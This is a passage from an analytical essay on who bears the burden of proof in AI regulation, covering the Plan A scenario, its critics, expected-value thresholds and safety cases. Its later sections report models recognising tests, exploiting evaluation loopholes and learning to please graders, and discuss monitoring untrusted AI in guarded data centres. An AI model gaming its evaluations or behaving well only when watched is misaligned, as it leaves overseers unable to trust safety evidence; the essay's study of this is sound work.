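Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that severity belongs in the justification. On this reading, the scale sets how much justification a measure needs, and a planner can cite the size of the possible loss as that justification. This seems the most sensible way to use the scale. But because they also reject calculations based on the probability of AI catastrophe, they need another account of how a small or unknown chance of a very large loss can provide enough justification, and they have not given one.

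The paper's discussion of alternatives fills part of the gap. A measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive one would deal with the risk, so the bar should be lower for harms that resilience would not help with. For example, a government can prepare for a cyberattack by backing up its data, but it cannot prepare to recover from human extinction. If planners can show that a particular danger leaves no chance of recovery, they remove one of the main reasons for demanding more evidence from them.

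### How quickly restrictions wear away

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection to strict measures is that they would not work for long. In May 2026 they estimated that public access lags the frontier by a few months at most, because of open models and paid access to closed ones. If nonproliferation can delay access by only that long, they argue, preparing for the end of the delay is more urgent.

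Recent estimates mostly support them. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) checks when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open models. By this measure, the best open model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks each model can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, one of the areas where people worry most about misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag there at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's overall figure.

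These comparisons use released models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the best existing systems could have a longer lead. The figures were also measured while governments allowed open releases. A licensing law could cover open models too, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who make the leading open model. The best American open model was 177 days behind, so even a complete American ban on open releases would leave a stronger Chinese model available. An effective restriction would need an agreement with China, as the planners' treaty proposes.

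A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Suppose testers discover in January that a new model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the government delays its release. If open models catch up in July, the delay will have prevented the attacks if the utilities fixed the flaws by May, but only postponed them by six months if the repairs take two years. Restriction and resilience work together here, because the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for the short run.

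The argument is different for a loss of control, which could begin inside the leading company before anyone else had a comparable system. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do. On current figures, "long before" might mean only three to seven months. If so, a licence covering only the leading companies would delay the danger by about that long, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems.

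### The missing quadrant

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how transformative AI could be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL and explained its position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, habit and the time needed for clinical trials. They place many AI executives among those who see the power but overlook the obstacles, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who see only the obstacles tend to treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put themselves in the neglected quadrant, among people who take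 both seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues are wary of drastic measures, but they also object to preserving present arrangements as a goal in itself. They say that slowing change can buy valuable time, and they want serious reform of institutions, including faster ways to test drugs. Because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defense, to become central, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio.

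Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which is how the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive. They plan to test this possibility with long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Repeating the tests could give early warning if the normal technology view is failing. It would help if Kapoor and colleagues said in advance which result would lead them to lower the bar for extraordinary measures, just as they ask planners to say where the restrictions would stop.

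## AI 2040: Plan A and the costs of planning too much or too little

The AI Futures Project has said more precisely than most planners where its restrictions would start and stop. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good decisions and every other country pursues its own interests. The group announced the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

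In the story, the American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, expecting to find 98.5% of them. As *Introducing Plan A* explains, the chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. Private companies continue to train and sell AI there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when it reaches about the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these systems then work on aligning AI with people's intentions, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

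The burden of proof seems to vary with the decision. In the discussion of the group's announcement, a reply defending the plan describes companies as "required to make solid safety cases", meaning structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a given use. A company that could not make one would presumably have to wait, so the developer would bear the burden. But *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says regulators would "set a low floor by banning the most obviously dangerous" research practices. A regulator who had to show that a practice was obviously dangerous would bear a heavy burden. The two statements are consistent if developers must justify running a more capable system and regulators must justify banning a line of research.

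### Trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to the plan. He doubts that anyone can design such a large transition in advance. He says governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, whereas a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy resembles the worst kinds of central planning. He thinks such a plan fixes too much in advance and leaves people too little room to learn from their mistakes. Krier would rather let societies muddle through as they always have, and reserve precaution for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity.

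Krier's best evidence concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Researchers know far more about AI models today than they did in 2019, and he thinks they would be in a much worse position if developers had paused then. He thinks it is a mistake to separate safety research from ordinary development, because people learn about a technology by building it.

The authors reply that Plan A allows more trial and error than a race does. They expect a race to leave companies a few months at most to test alignment methods before they hand control to AIs that they have to trust. The plan would add ten years. Companies would also have to publish their research, so outsiders could learn from the experiments. The authors agree with Krier that a pause at a low level of capability, such as GPT-2's, teaches researchers little, so they would let companies continue to roughly the most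 capable systems that people can still control, and pause there.

This is a good answer about experiments on AI systems, but a less convincing one about experiments in policy, which Krier also has in mind when he recommends competing and overlapping institutions. If one country licenses models and another relies on lawsuits, people can compare the results and copy whichever works better. Under Plan A, countries could vary many of their rules but would all have the same ceiling, so nobody could find out what a different ceiling would have done. One reader of the reply made a similar point about the duty to publish research. The duty might give policymakers more room to adjust later, but it is "a very big upfront change", so a person could fairly think the plan settles too much at the start.

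Other readers disliked the reply's tone. One called parts of it "disingenuous nitpicking" because the authors had accused Krier of misrepresenting them where he simply disagreed. The group later softened the tone and withdrew two of the accusations. In the same discussion, one of the authors conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly. He preferred to call the plan market-based because it would limit the total amount of some things and let companies trade permits for them, but he admitted that limits on new algorithms are harder to arrange that way.

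### How much a planner must know in advance

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok sets a very high standard for planners in a comment that the blogger Zvi reproduces in full in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Tabarrok opposes big sacrifices of property rights or transfers of power to new institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He doesn't think wanting time to work out what to do justifies them. He asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company at first kept from the public because of its potential for misuse. He also expects companies to keep improving alignment without a plan, because customers want products that follow instructions.

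Tabarrok would make planners prove both that the danger is clear and that they know how to deal with it. The second requirement is too strict. In the earlier calculation about waiting, a delay was worthwhile when researchers had a good enough chance of learning how to avert the harm. People who already knew how to make superintelligence safe would have little need to wait. Zvi complains that a standard like Tabarrok's permits a response only after it is too late. That criticism is fair if the evidence becomes clear only when a system is already out of control.

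Tabarrok's question about 2023 is harder for planners to answer, because it suggests that researchers learn very little during a pause. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that the plan would let companies scale quickly to the level of top human experts before pausing. Tabarrok replied that the plan's first recommendation was still to buy time. He is right, but buying time is more useful when researchers have something relevant to study. In the story's mid-2030s, they would have systems much closer to the dangerous ones and could also use those systems as assistants.

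They would have to do this without being sure they could trust the assistants. The plan relies on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, where humans and AIs from other companies monitor them. Its supporters think this would work for systems as capable as the best humans, but not for superintelligence. They say that if it would not work even for the less capable systems, the pause would have to come earlier, at whatever level people could still control. A planner therefore needs some evidence about where that level is before letting companies approach it.

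Customers reward AI that follows instructions in daily use. But they cannot easily tell whether a system would still follow instructions if it had enough power to ignore them, so they are unlikely to pay much extra for one that would.

### Controls that outlast the danger

Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Zvi quotes at length, objects mainly to what the controls would do to a free society. He thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule, but he calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He favors outside audits of AI companies, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very fast, escape control and act against people.

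Krier gives a more specific reason for the same fear. He thinks the plan's inspectors, who would look for countries breaking the agreement, would do little to stop a government that kept to it but abused its new powers at home.

Scott Alexander replied to such critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the rules for AI chips with American rules for Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug that can be addictive. Factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually contain software that let either government halt them. He estimates that this would move the chip industry from about the middle to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. People would keep their phones and laptops. He admits that the plan has larger drawbacks, including a ban on training new open models and possibly a temporary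 tax on consumer devices if their numbers grew so much that someone could secretly combine them to train a dangerous AI.

Alexander makes a good case that the immediate burden would be tolerable. The comparison with Xanax is less helpful for judging the risk of abuse, because no government could take over a country by controlling its supply of Xanax. By the 2030s in the story, AI does most of the work in the economy, so a government that could stop the chips could stop nearly everything. Alexander himself plausibly suggests that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open models, which concentrates power, but leave out the duty to publish research, which is meant to spread it.

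The AI Futures Project answers that the American president already has such powers. He can block a model's release with export controls or direct a company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give orders to industry. In the group's view, monitoring the data centres would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. One reader objected that using these powers takes a great deal of political capital and that the government might lose in court. The difference matters because Plan A would make some of these interventions routine, and an official who wanted to abuse them would meet less resistance.

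The basic threshold for a restriction, *C*/(*eL*), leaves this danger out. Suppose the controls have a chance *r* of hardening into a permanent loss *A*, such as a government that nobody can ever remove. The average cost of restricting AI is then *C* + *rA*, whether or not AI was dangerous, and planning pays when

*p* > (*C* + *rA*)/(*eL*).

The table uses the earlier figures, *C* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.5, with *A* = 400.

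| Chance that the controls harden (*r*) | Loss from over-planning | Loss from under-planning | Danger needed to justify the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 5% | 30 | 470 | 6% |
| 20% | 90 | 410 | 18% |

A person who puts the danger from AI at 10% should support the plan if *r* is below 10% and oppose it if *r* is above. So Naam could accept a planner's estimate of the danger and still reject the plan. More evidence that AI is dangerous would answer his objection only if it raised *p* a lot.

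Setting *A* at 400 treats permanent tyranny as less bad than the catastrophe, on the assumption that people would survive it and some of their lives would be worth living. Someone who thinks the two equally bad would set *A* at 1,000, and the threshold at *r* = 5% would then be 12%.

Planners can also lower the threshold by protecting people from the planners themselves. Reducing *r* from 20% to 5% lowers the threshold from 18% to 6%, the same drop they would get by persuading everyone that the possible catastrophe was three times as large. Court review, limits on who can order a shutdown, and public records of every order would all help reduce *r*. These safeguards would add to *C*, but with these figures they would be well worth having even if they more than doubled it.

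Irreversibility therefore counts against some kinds of planning as well as some kinds of building. Planners often say that a bad regulation can be repealed but extinction cannot be undone, and this is true of most regulations. It is less clear that people could reverse control over the technology on which an army, a police force and an economy all depend, because those who wanted to might no longer have the power to do so.

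### If power would concentrate anyway

Plan A also warns of permanent tyranny, but as a result of the race. In Alexander's account, the default is that one company wins and takes over much of the world's work. It might then merge with the most ambitious parts of its government, or one might seize control of the other, and ordinary people would have little say. Plan A predicts that, if it is adopted, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035.

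To include this, let *s* be the chance that unplanned development leads to the same permanent loss *A*, and let *r* now be the chance of that loss under the plan from any cause. Both courses of action carry the risk, so only the difference between them affects the choice. Planning pays when

*p* > (*C* + (*r* − *s*)*A*)/(*eL*).

If *r* and *s* are both 20%, the threshold falls from 18% back to 2%. If *r* is 20% and *s* is 10%, the threshold is 10%. If *r* is 5% and *s* is 10%, the threshold is below zero, so the plan would be worthwhile even if AI had no chance of escaping human control, because the plan would prevent more tyranny than it caused.

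Zvi complains that Naam compares Plan A with a future in which nobody restricts AI and nothing goes seriously wrong. If so, Naam has counted *r* but left out *s*. Planners can make the opposite mistake by comparing their plan, carried out by wise and honest officials, with the race at its worst. The story assumes good American decisions from the start, so it is little help in estimating *r* under the officials a country is likely to have.

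Krier has some evidence that *r* is larger than *s*. He points out that governments made the horrors of the past possible more often than businesses did. But that record comes from a time when both rulers and business owners depended on workers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company with enough capable AI would need far fewer of them, so history is a weaker guide to both numbers.

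Alexander says critics who reject the plan owe people an explanation of how they would stop AI companies from gaining too much power. This is reasonable up to a point, since a critic who says the plan would concentrate power should have some view about what would happen without it. But the critic does not need a complete alternative. It would be enough to show that the plan increases the risk of permanent tyranny, compared with the race, by enough to outweigh the protection it gives against the catastrophe.

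### What happens if the plan fails

A plan can also do harm by breaking down. Tom Davidson illustrates this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* with a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then puts up enormous buildings of dry wood to study the fire. If the fire gets in later, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

Plan A would hold back AI software from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in chips would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the plan. If it broke down in 2040, after four, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would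 have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

The plan relies on a mutual threat to deter violations. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. Davidson doubts that either country would detect a violation and respond within days, but he doubts even more that it would choose to respond. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because that country would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies.

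In the formula, *e* is the fraction of the danger that the plan removes, and Davidson's argument shows that *e* could be negative. Suppose the agreement has an even chance of holding, which is close to the authors' estimate, and that it removes four-fifths of the danger if it holds but doubles the danger if it breaks down. A person who puts the danger at 10% without the plan should then expect either 2% or 20% with it, for an average of 11%, and should reject the plan even if it had no other drawbacks. For a person who starts at 99%, a breakdown can add only one percentage point, because the danger cannot rise above 100%. The plan lowers that person's average to about 60%, which is a large improvement.

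These figures somewhat understate the case for Plan A. An agreement that collapsed in its ninth year would still have given researchers nine years to work on alignment, and a seriously impaired agreement might still do some good. But the example shows why people with moderate fears can be more hostile to an ambitious plan than people who think disaster is nearly certain, even though both groups want to avoid the same outcome.

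Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall, but he leans toward the opposite order, limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. He argues that this would keep more options open, because governments could add chips later if they needed them but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that new software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that companies might turn to systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

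A reader of the group's announcement would go further and dismantle advanced chip factories and the machines inside them. If the agreement then failed, the reader expected companies to need 10 to 20 years to catch up, which would leave time to negotiate another one. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project would have a bigger advantage in a world with few chips. Dismantling the factories would also be a much more expensive mistake if advanced AI turned out to be safe. Planners who want time to recover if their plan fails may therefore have to accept greater losses if it proves unnecessary.

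### Going too slowly

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives four reasons to end the delay after a decade or two, even if delay makes AI safer.

Agreements between rivals tend not to last. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades but lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If governments wait fifty years, the agreement will probably collapse before it has served its purpose. China might also cheat by secretly using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not find to develop a dangerous military AI, which the group thinks would take somewhat more than ten years.

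Alexander also expects chips and algorithms to keep improving. Training that now needs a city-sized data centre might later need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and inspectors would need far more intrusive powers to find every laboratory. Waiting for safer AI leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help them avoid. As researchers make progress on alignment, the danger from AI falls while the risk from these other dangers accumulates, until another year of waiting does more harm than good.

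The points about cheating and cheaper training also bear on *r*. A government maintaining the ceiling for fifty years would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, so it would need broader powers over time. A short plan needs only inspections of large data centres, which makes it cheaper and, in Naam's terms, safer.

Alexander sets no firm deadline, however. He would hand certain powers, such as the final say over nuclear weapons, to aligned AIs around 2040. If those AIs then said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that time. The reply that mentioned safety cases also allowed for a longer pause if researchers did not solve alignment within a couple of years of AI reaching top human ability.

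This leads to the fear of an indefinite pause. If the ceiling can rise only when a company proves that its next system is safe, a reviewer who is never satisfied can block it forever without having to show that the system is dangerous. One reader of the announcement, for example, put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continued roughly as they are. This person would probably reject any safety case from those companies, and if all the reviewers had to agree, one such reviewer could keep the ceiling from rising. Another reader expected stock markets to crash when governments announced the plan, partly because investors would doubt that a temporary pause would ever end. Someone replied that investors should also see a good chance that it would end soon.

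A fixed end date would remove the veto, but a developer that knew the ceiling would rise in 2040 regardless would have less reason to produce evidence of safety. Its critics would then have to prove danger just as the systems became most capable. It might be better to require reviewers who refuse a safety case to say which claim the evidence fails to support and what result would change their minds. A refusal without reasons would not count, but the developer would still bear the burden of proof.

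Some people worry much more that officials will approve too easily. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favors a complete halt, thinks honest research would probably show that people should back away from superintelligence, and that they would be unlikely to do so. "AI 2040: Plan A" describes a future in which regulators accept a flawed safety case. Governments and companies would expect to become much richer and stronger by raising the ceiling, so premature approval seems at least as likely as a permanent veto.

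The cost of an indefinite pause depends on what people would have to give up. If each year cost 10, ten years would cost 100 and fifty years would cost 500. With *L* = 1,000, *e* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, the threshold would be 20% for the ten-year pause and 100% for the fifty-year one, so nobody could ever justify the longer pause. *AI 2040: Plan A* puts the yearly cost far lower. In its scenario, people already have AI as capable as the best human experts, and GDP might double every year during the slowdown, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Krier thinks the scenario moves much too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that can replace workers. Zvi also finds the forecast too optimistic, though he thinks the recommendation would still hold if growth were slower.

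### When each side is right

Zvi calls disbelief in superintelligence the strongest objection to Plan A, and agrees that people who do not expect it soon should oppose the plan. AI 2040 assumes that superintelligence will arrive by 2040 unless governments make a huge effort to stop it. Critics call the plan naive about politics and careless about freedom, but do not seem to find it naive to assume that a transition to superintelligence would go well without a plan. Vitalik Buterin makes a similar point to Zvi's about the whole argument. He thinks the critics' position makes complete sense if AI is a normal technology and none if superintelligence is possible by 2030, and he does not know which is true.

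This explains why disagreements about the separate numbers are so hard to settle. People who expect superintelligence tend to give both *p* and *s* high values, since a system that could escape control could also make its owner far too powerful, while people who expect a normal technology tend to give both low values. The chance that controls harden does not fall in the same way, because a government can abuse its power over chips even if those chips could never have produced a superintelligence.

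The calculation can include Buterin's uncertainty. Suppose *p* and *s* are both 20% if superintelligence is coming and zero if it isn't, while *r* is 5% either way and the other figures stay the same. If superintelligence is coming, the plan prevents expected losses of 100 from the catastrophe and 80 from unplanned concentration of power, but causes an expected loss of 30, for a net gain of 150. If it isn't coming, the plan loses 30. Planning is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance that superintelligence is coming above one in six. But if *r* is 20%, the plan gains 90 if superintelligence is coming and loses the same amount if it isn't, so planning is worthwhile only for someone who thinks superintelligence is more likely than not.

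Alexander pays too little attention to the possibility that he is wrong. He writes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything "and none of this really matters". It would matter to people who had waited longer for those inventions, and it would matter a great deal if the controls had become permanent. Buterin looks for policies that would help whether or not Alexander is right, such as better defenses against pandemics and more secure hardware. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on which events would justify a slowdown. Zvi supports the defensive work but doubts that it would be enough against superintelligence.

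Alexander has a better answer to people who want clearer evidence before accepting the controls. He does not expect any government to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be too obvious to miss. Until then, he wants people to know the plan exists and to take modest, reversible steps that would make it possible later. This would spare a normal world most of the burden. But governments would then adopt the plan in a crisis, when they are most likely to take the powers it offers and postpone the limits on them. To keep *r* low, planners will need to draft those limits, and preferably get them passed into law, before the crisis.

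## Safety cases: what evidence could meet the burden

Plan A would require companies to have solid safety cases before running more capable systems, and Tegmark would ask the makers of superintelligence for something similar. Both proposals assume a company could collect enough evidence to convince a fair-minded reviewer. In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, people already disagreed about who should supply such evidence and what to conclude when nobody has any.

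### Dividing the burden

In 2023, the campaigner Holly Elmore called for a global pause on developing the most capable AI models until it was safe to proceed. She objected that the burden was on the public to show AI might be dangerous, and wanted companies to have to prove their products safe instead.

An opponent replied that societies have usually let people sell a new technology and restricted it after seeing the harm, as they did with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even American drug companies did not have to prove their products safe until 1938. The opponent feared that a stricter rule would have stifled much innovation. Perhaps it would have, but the examples weaken the case for the older practice. Asbestos killed workers for decades, and Congress passed the 1938 drug law after an untested medicine killed about a hundred people.

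Another participant proposed dividing the burden. Critics would have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and the maker of a particular system would then have to show that it was safe. This participant thought critics had already done their part. The same reasoning would apply to nuclear technology. Nobody should have to justify refining ore when there is no reason to fear it, but once physicists had explained how a chain reaction could cause an explosion, it was reasonable, even before Hiroshima, to ask bomb makers to show that an accident was unlikely.

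The opponent thought this argument made sense but was a better case for something like drug approval, in which each company defends its own product, than for a pause. A pause seemed to require proof that AI in general could be safe. Someone else answered that the two policies could be nearly identical. If a pause exempts any system whose developer proves it safe, then, like an approval law, it forbids each system until its developer does so.

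Dividing the burden gives each side a question it can work on, but "could be dangerous in principle" is a very low standard for critics to meet. Kitchen knives are dangerous in that sense. The threshold *C*/(*eL*) suggests a better standard, under which critics should have to show enough danger to justify the cost of what they ask for. Requiring a company to write down why it thinks a model is safe costs little, so a small chance of a large loss would justify it. Keeping the model off the market whenever those reasons fall short costs much more, so critics should need a stronger case for it.

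### Arguing from uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that critics had not made their case. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought that long reflection makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to imagine destruction than how a complicated society will hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge". In a podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that the worriers were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

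Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander also considered several better arguments that Cowen might have been making, including that technologies have almost never threatened humanity, so we should start from a very low base rate. But the base rate depends on which cases we count. About a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. By Alexander's account, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

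Another candidate argument was that extinction must be improbable because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and anyone could make an attack look as unlikely as they liked by adding more possibilities. The number of possibilities listed is not evidence of whether the aliens are dangerous.

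Alexander is right about this, but he makes a similar mistake when he writes that we should give a statement a probability of 50% if we know nothing about it. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a probability of 50%, so neither side can derive a probability from complete ignorance.

Cowen's better argument was that nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. He thought American dominance and slow technological change were ending anyway, so people should ask what they would get in return for the upheaval. This is a good reason to compare building AI with a realistic alternative, but not to expect that building it will turn out better. Cowen is agnostic about AI's effects, yet he predicts that its benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. If nobody can foresee those effects, his prediction needs evidence as much as Alexander's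 33% estimate of the chance of extinction does.

### The parts of a safety case

A developer can present its evidence in a safety case, the kind of argument Plan A would require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this argument must be about outcomes: the company has to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use, and cannot just list the tests it ran or the standards it followed. Industries such as energy and transport used to rely on design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that companies could follow every rule without ever asking whether the whole plant was safe. A safety case requires the company to address that question, and it puts the burden of persuasion on the company because reviewers assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

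In the table's example, a company wants to release a model that it believes is not capable enough to be much use to criminal hackers.

| Part | What the company sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | The model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | An amateur with the model is still less effective than a trainee professional |
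| Evidence | Observations that support each step | Test results, and experts' reasons for thinking the tests realistic |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | People use the model only through the company's servers, for one year, without major retraining |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an argument might go. The company first describes how someone could use the model to do harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target. For example, an amateur might look for flaws in the software that runs a power station. The company focuses on the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

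Nobody can test the model on a real power station, so the company chooses substitute tasks, such as competitions in which players look for flaws in practice software. Suppose trainee professionals solve 40% of the tasks, amateurs solve 10%, and amateurs with the model solve 15%. The model has helped the amateurs a little, but they still solve far fewer tasks than the trainees. If the tasks are a good substitute for real attacks, the company has reasonable evidence for its claim.

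Goemans and colleagues also want the company to list "defeaters", meaning reasons the argument might fail. The practice software may be unlike the software in power stations. The testers may have used the model less skilfully than a determined criminal would. Criminals may invent a kind of attack that nobody thought to test. For that last problem, Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for new attacks after release and revising the case in response. This is sensible for a model on the company's own servers, but much less useful for an open model, which the company could not withdraw.

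The list of defeaters is probably the most useful part for settling disputes. A critic who thinks the practice software is unrealistic can say so, and the company can run a better test. This is more productive than trading assertions about whether the model is safe.

### When the model becomes more capable

Now suppose the company trains a better model, and amateurs who use it solve 38% of the tasks. The gap between that and the trainees' 40% may be due to chance, so the company can no longer claim with confidence that the model leaves amateurs less capable than trainees. With the next model, amateurs solve 60% and the claim is false. The company may still be able to show that the model is safe, but it needs a different argument.

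*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers treated this inconclusive evidence as a reason for more precautions and released the models with additional safeguards. The models would have stayed off the market if developers had to prove that they could not give such help, and could have been released without the safeguards if critics had to prove that they did.

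Buhl and colleagues list the arguments that remain once a model has a dangerous capability. A company can argue that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other, trusted AI systems have checked the model. Researchers had no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments at the time, and companies need them just as models become more dangerous. The arguments also require different evidence from a claim that the model lacks an ability, which depends on what the model can do when it tries. To show that a model is trustworthy, for example, a company needs to know what it will do when it has real power and nobody is testing it.

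Even a sound argument from inability holds only for a limited time. The essay *Don't Worry* compares this to early confidence that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible. A reaction does die out in natural uranium, but physicists learned to sustain one by slowing the neutrons, and they also made plutonium. The essay warns that strong evidence about known conditions may not hold outside them. Similarly, a model that fails a task today might succeed next year with better tools or more training. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore allows for a year of expected improvements, after which the company must prepare a new case.

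### Models that please their graders

Test results are less informative if a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. One reason may be their training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the grader sometimes rewards answers that only look good, the model may learn to satisfy the grader rather than do what the developer wanted.

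Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. As training progressed, the model became more likely to do what the grader wanted.

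Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 of them but wrongly fails 45 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 2% threshold from the earlier example. But if the dangerous models have learned to recognize the test and 90 of them pass, the chance rises to about 9.5% (90 of 945). It was 10% before the test, so the company has learned almost nothing.

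Repeating such a test thousands of times would not fix the problem, because the same models would pass each time. A company would need tests that models cannot tell from ordinary use, or evidence that does not depend on behavior, such as an understanding of what happens inside the model. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that even developers lacked that understanding.

### Whether anyone can meet the burden

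Whether a company can meet its burden depends on how strong the proof must be. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety objective that limits the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to below one in 10 million per year. A company could not show this from experience. If a system runs for *n* years without such an event, we can be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*, so the company would need 30 million years without a disaster. Running many copies at once would help only if they did not share the same flaws. Aircraft engineers can support very small figures by combining the measured failure rates of parts they understand, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that.

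The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If even one in a hundred flawed cases led to a disaster within a year, the chance of disaster would be about 0.2%, which is more than 20,000 times the limit. Finding the weakest claim would therefore help the company more than calculating the risk more precisely.

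Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI. They ask whether the risk is "unacceptable" and leave others to decide what that means after considering the benefits. This is more honest than a made-up number, but it would let reviewers reject every case because they distrust AI companies, or accept a poor one because they want the economic growth.

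A 2% limit would be much easier to meet than one in 10 million. By the same rule for estimating risk from experience, about 150 comparable systems without a disaster would be enough. Companies may be able to collect roughly that much evidence for modest improvements to today's chatbots. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the developer of the first one would have to rely on theory and on experience with weaker systems, whatever the limit.

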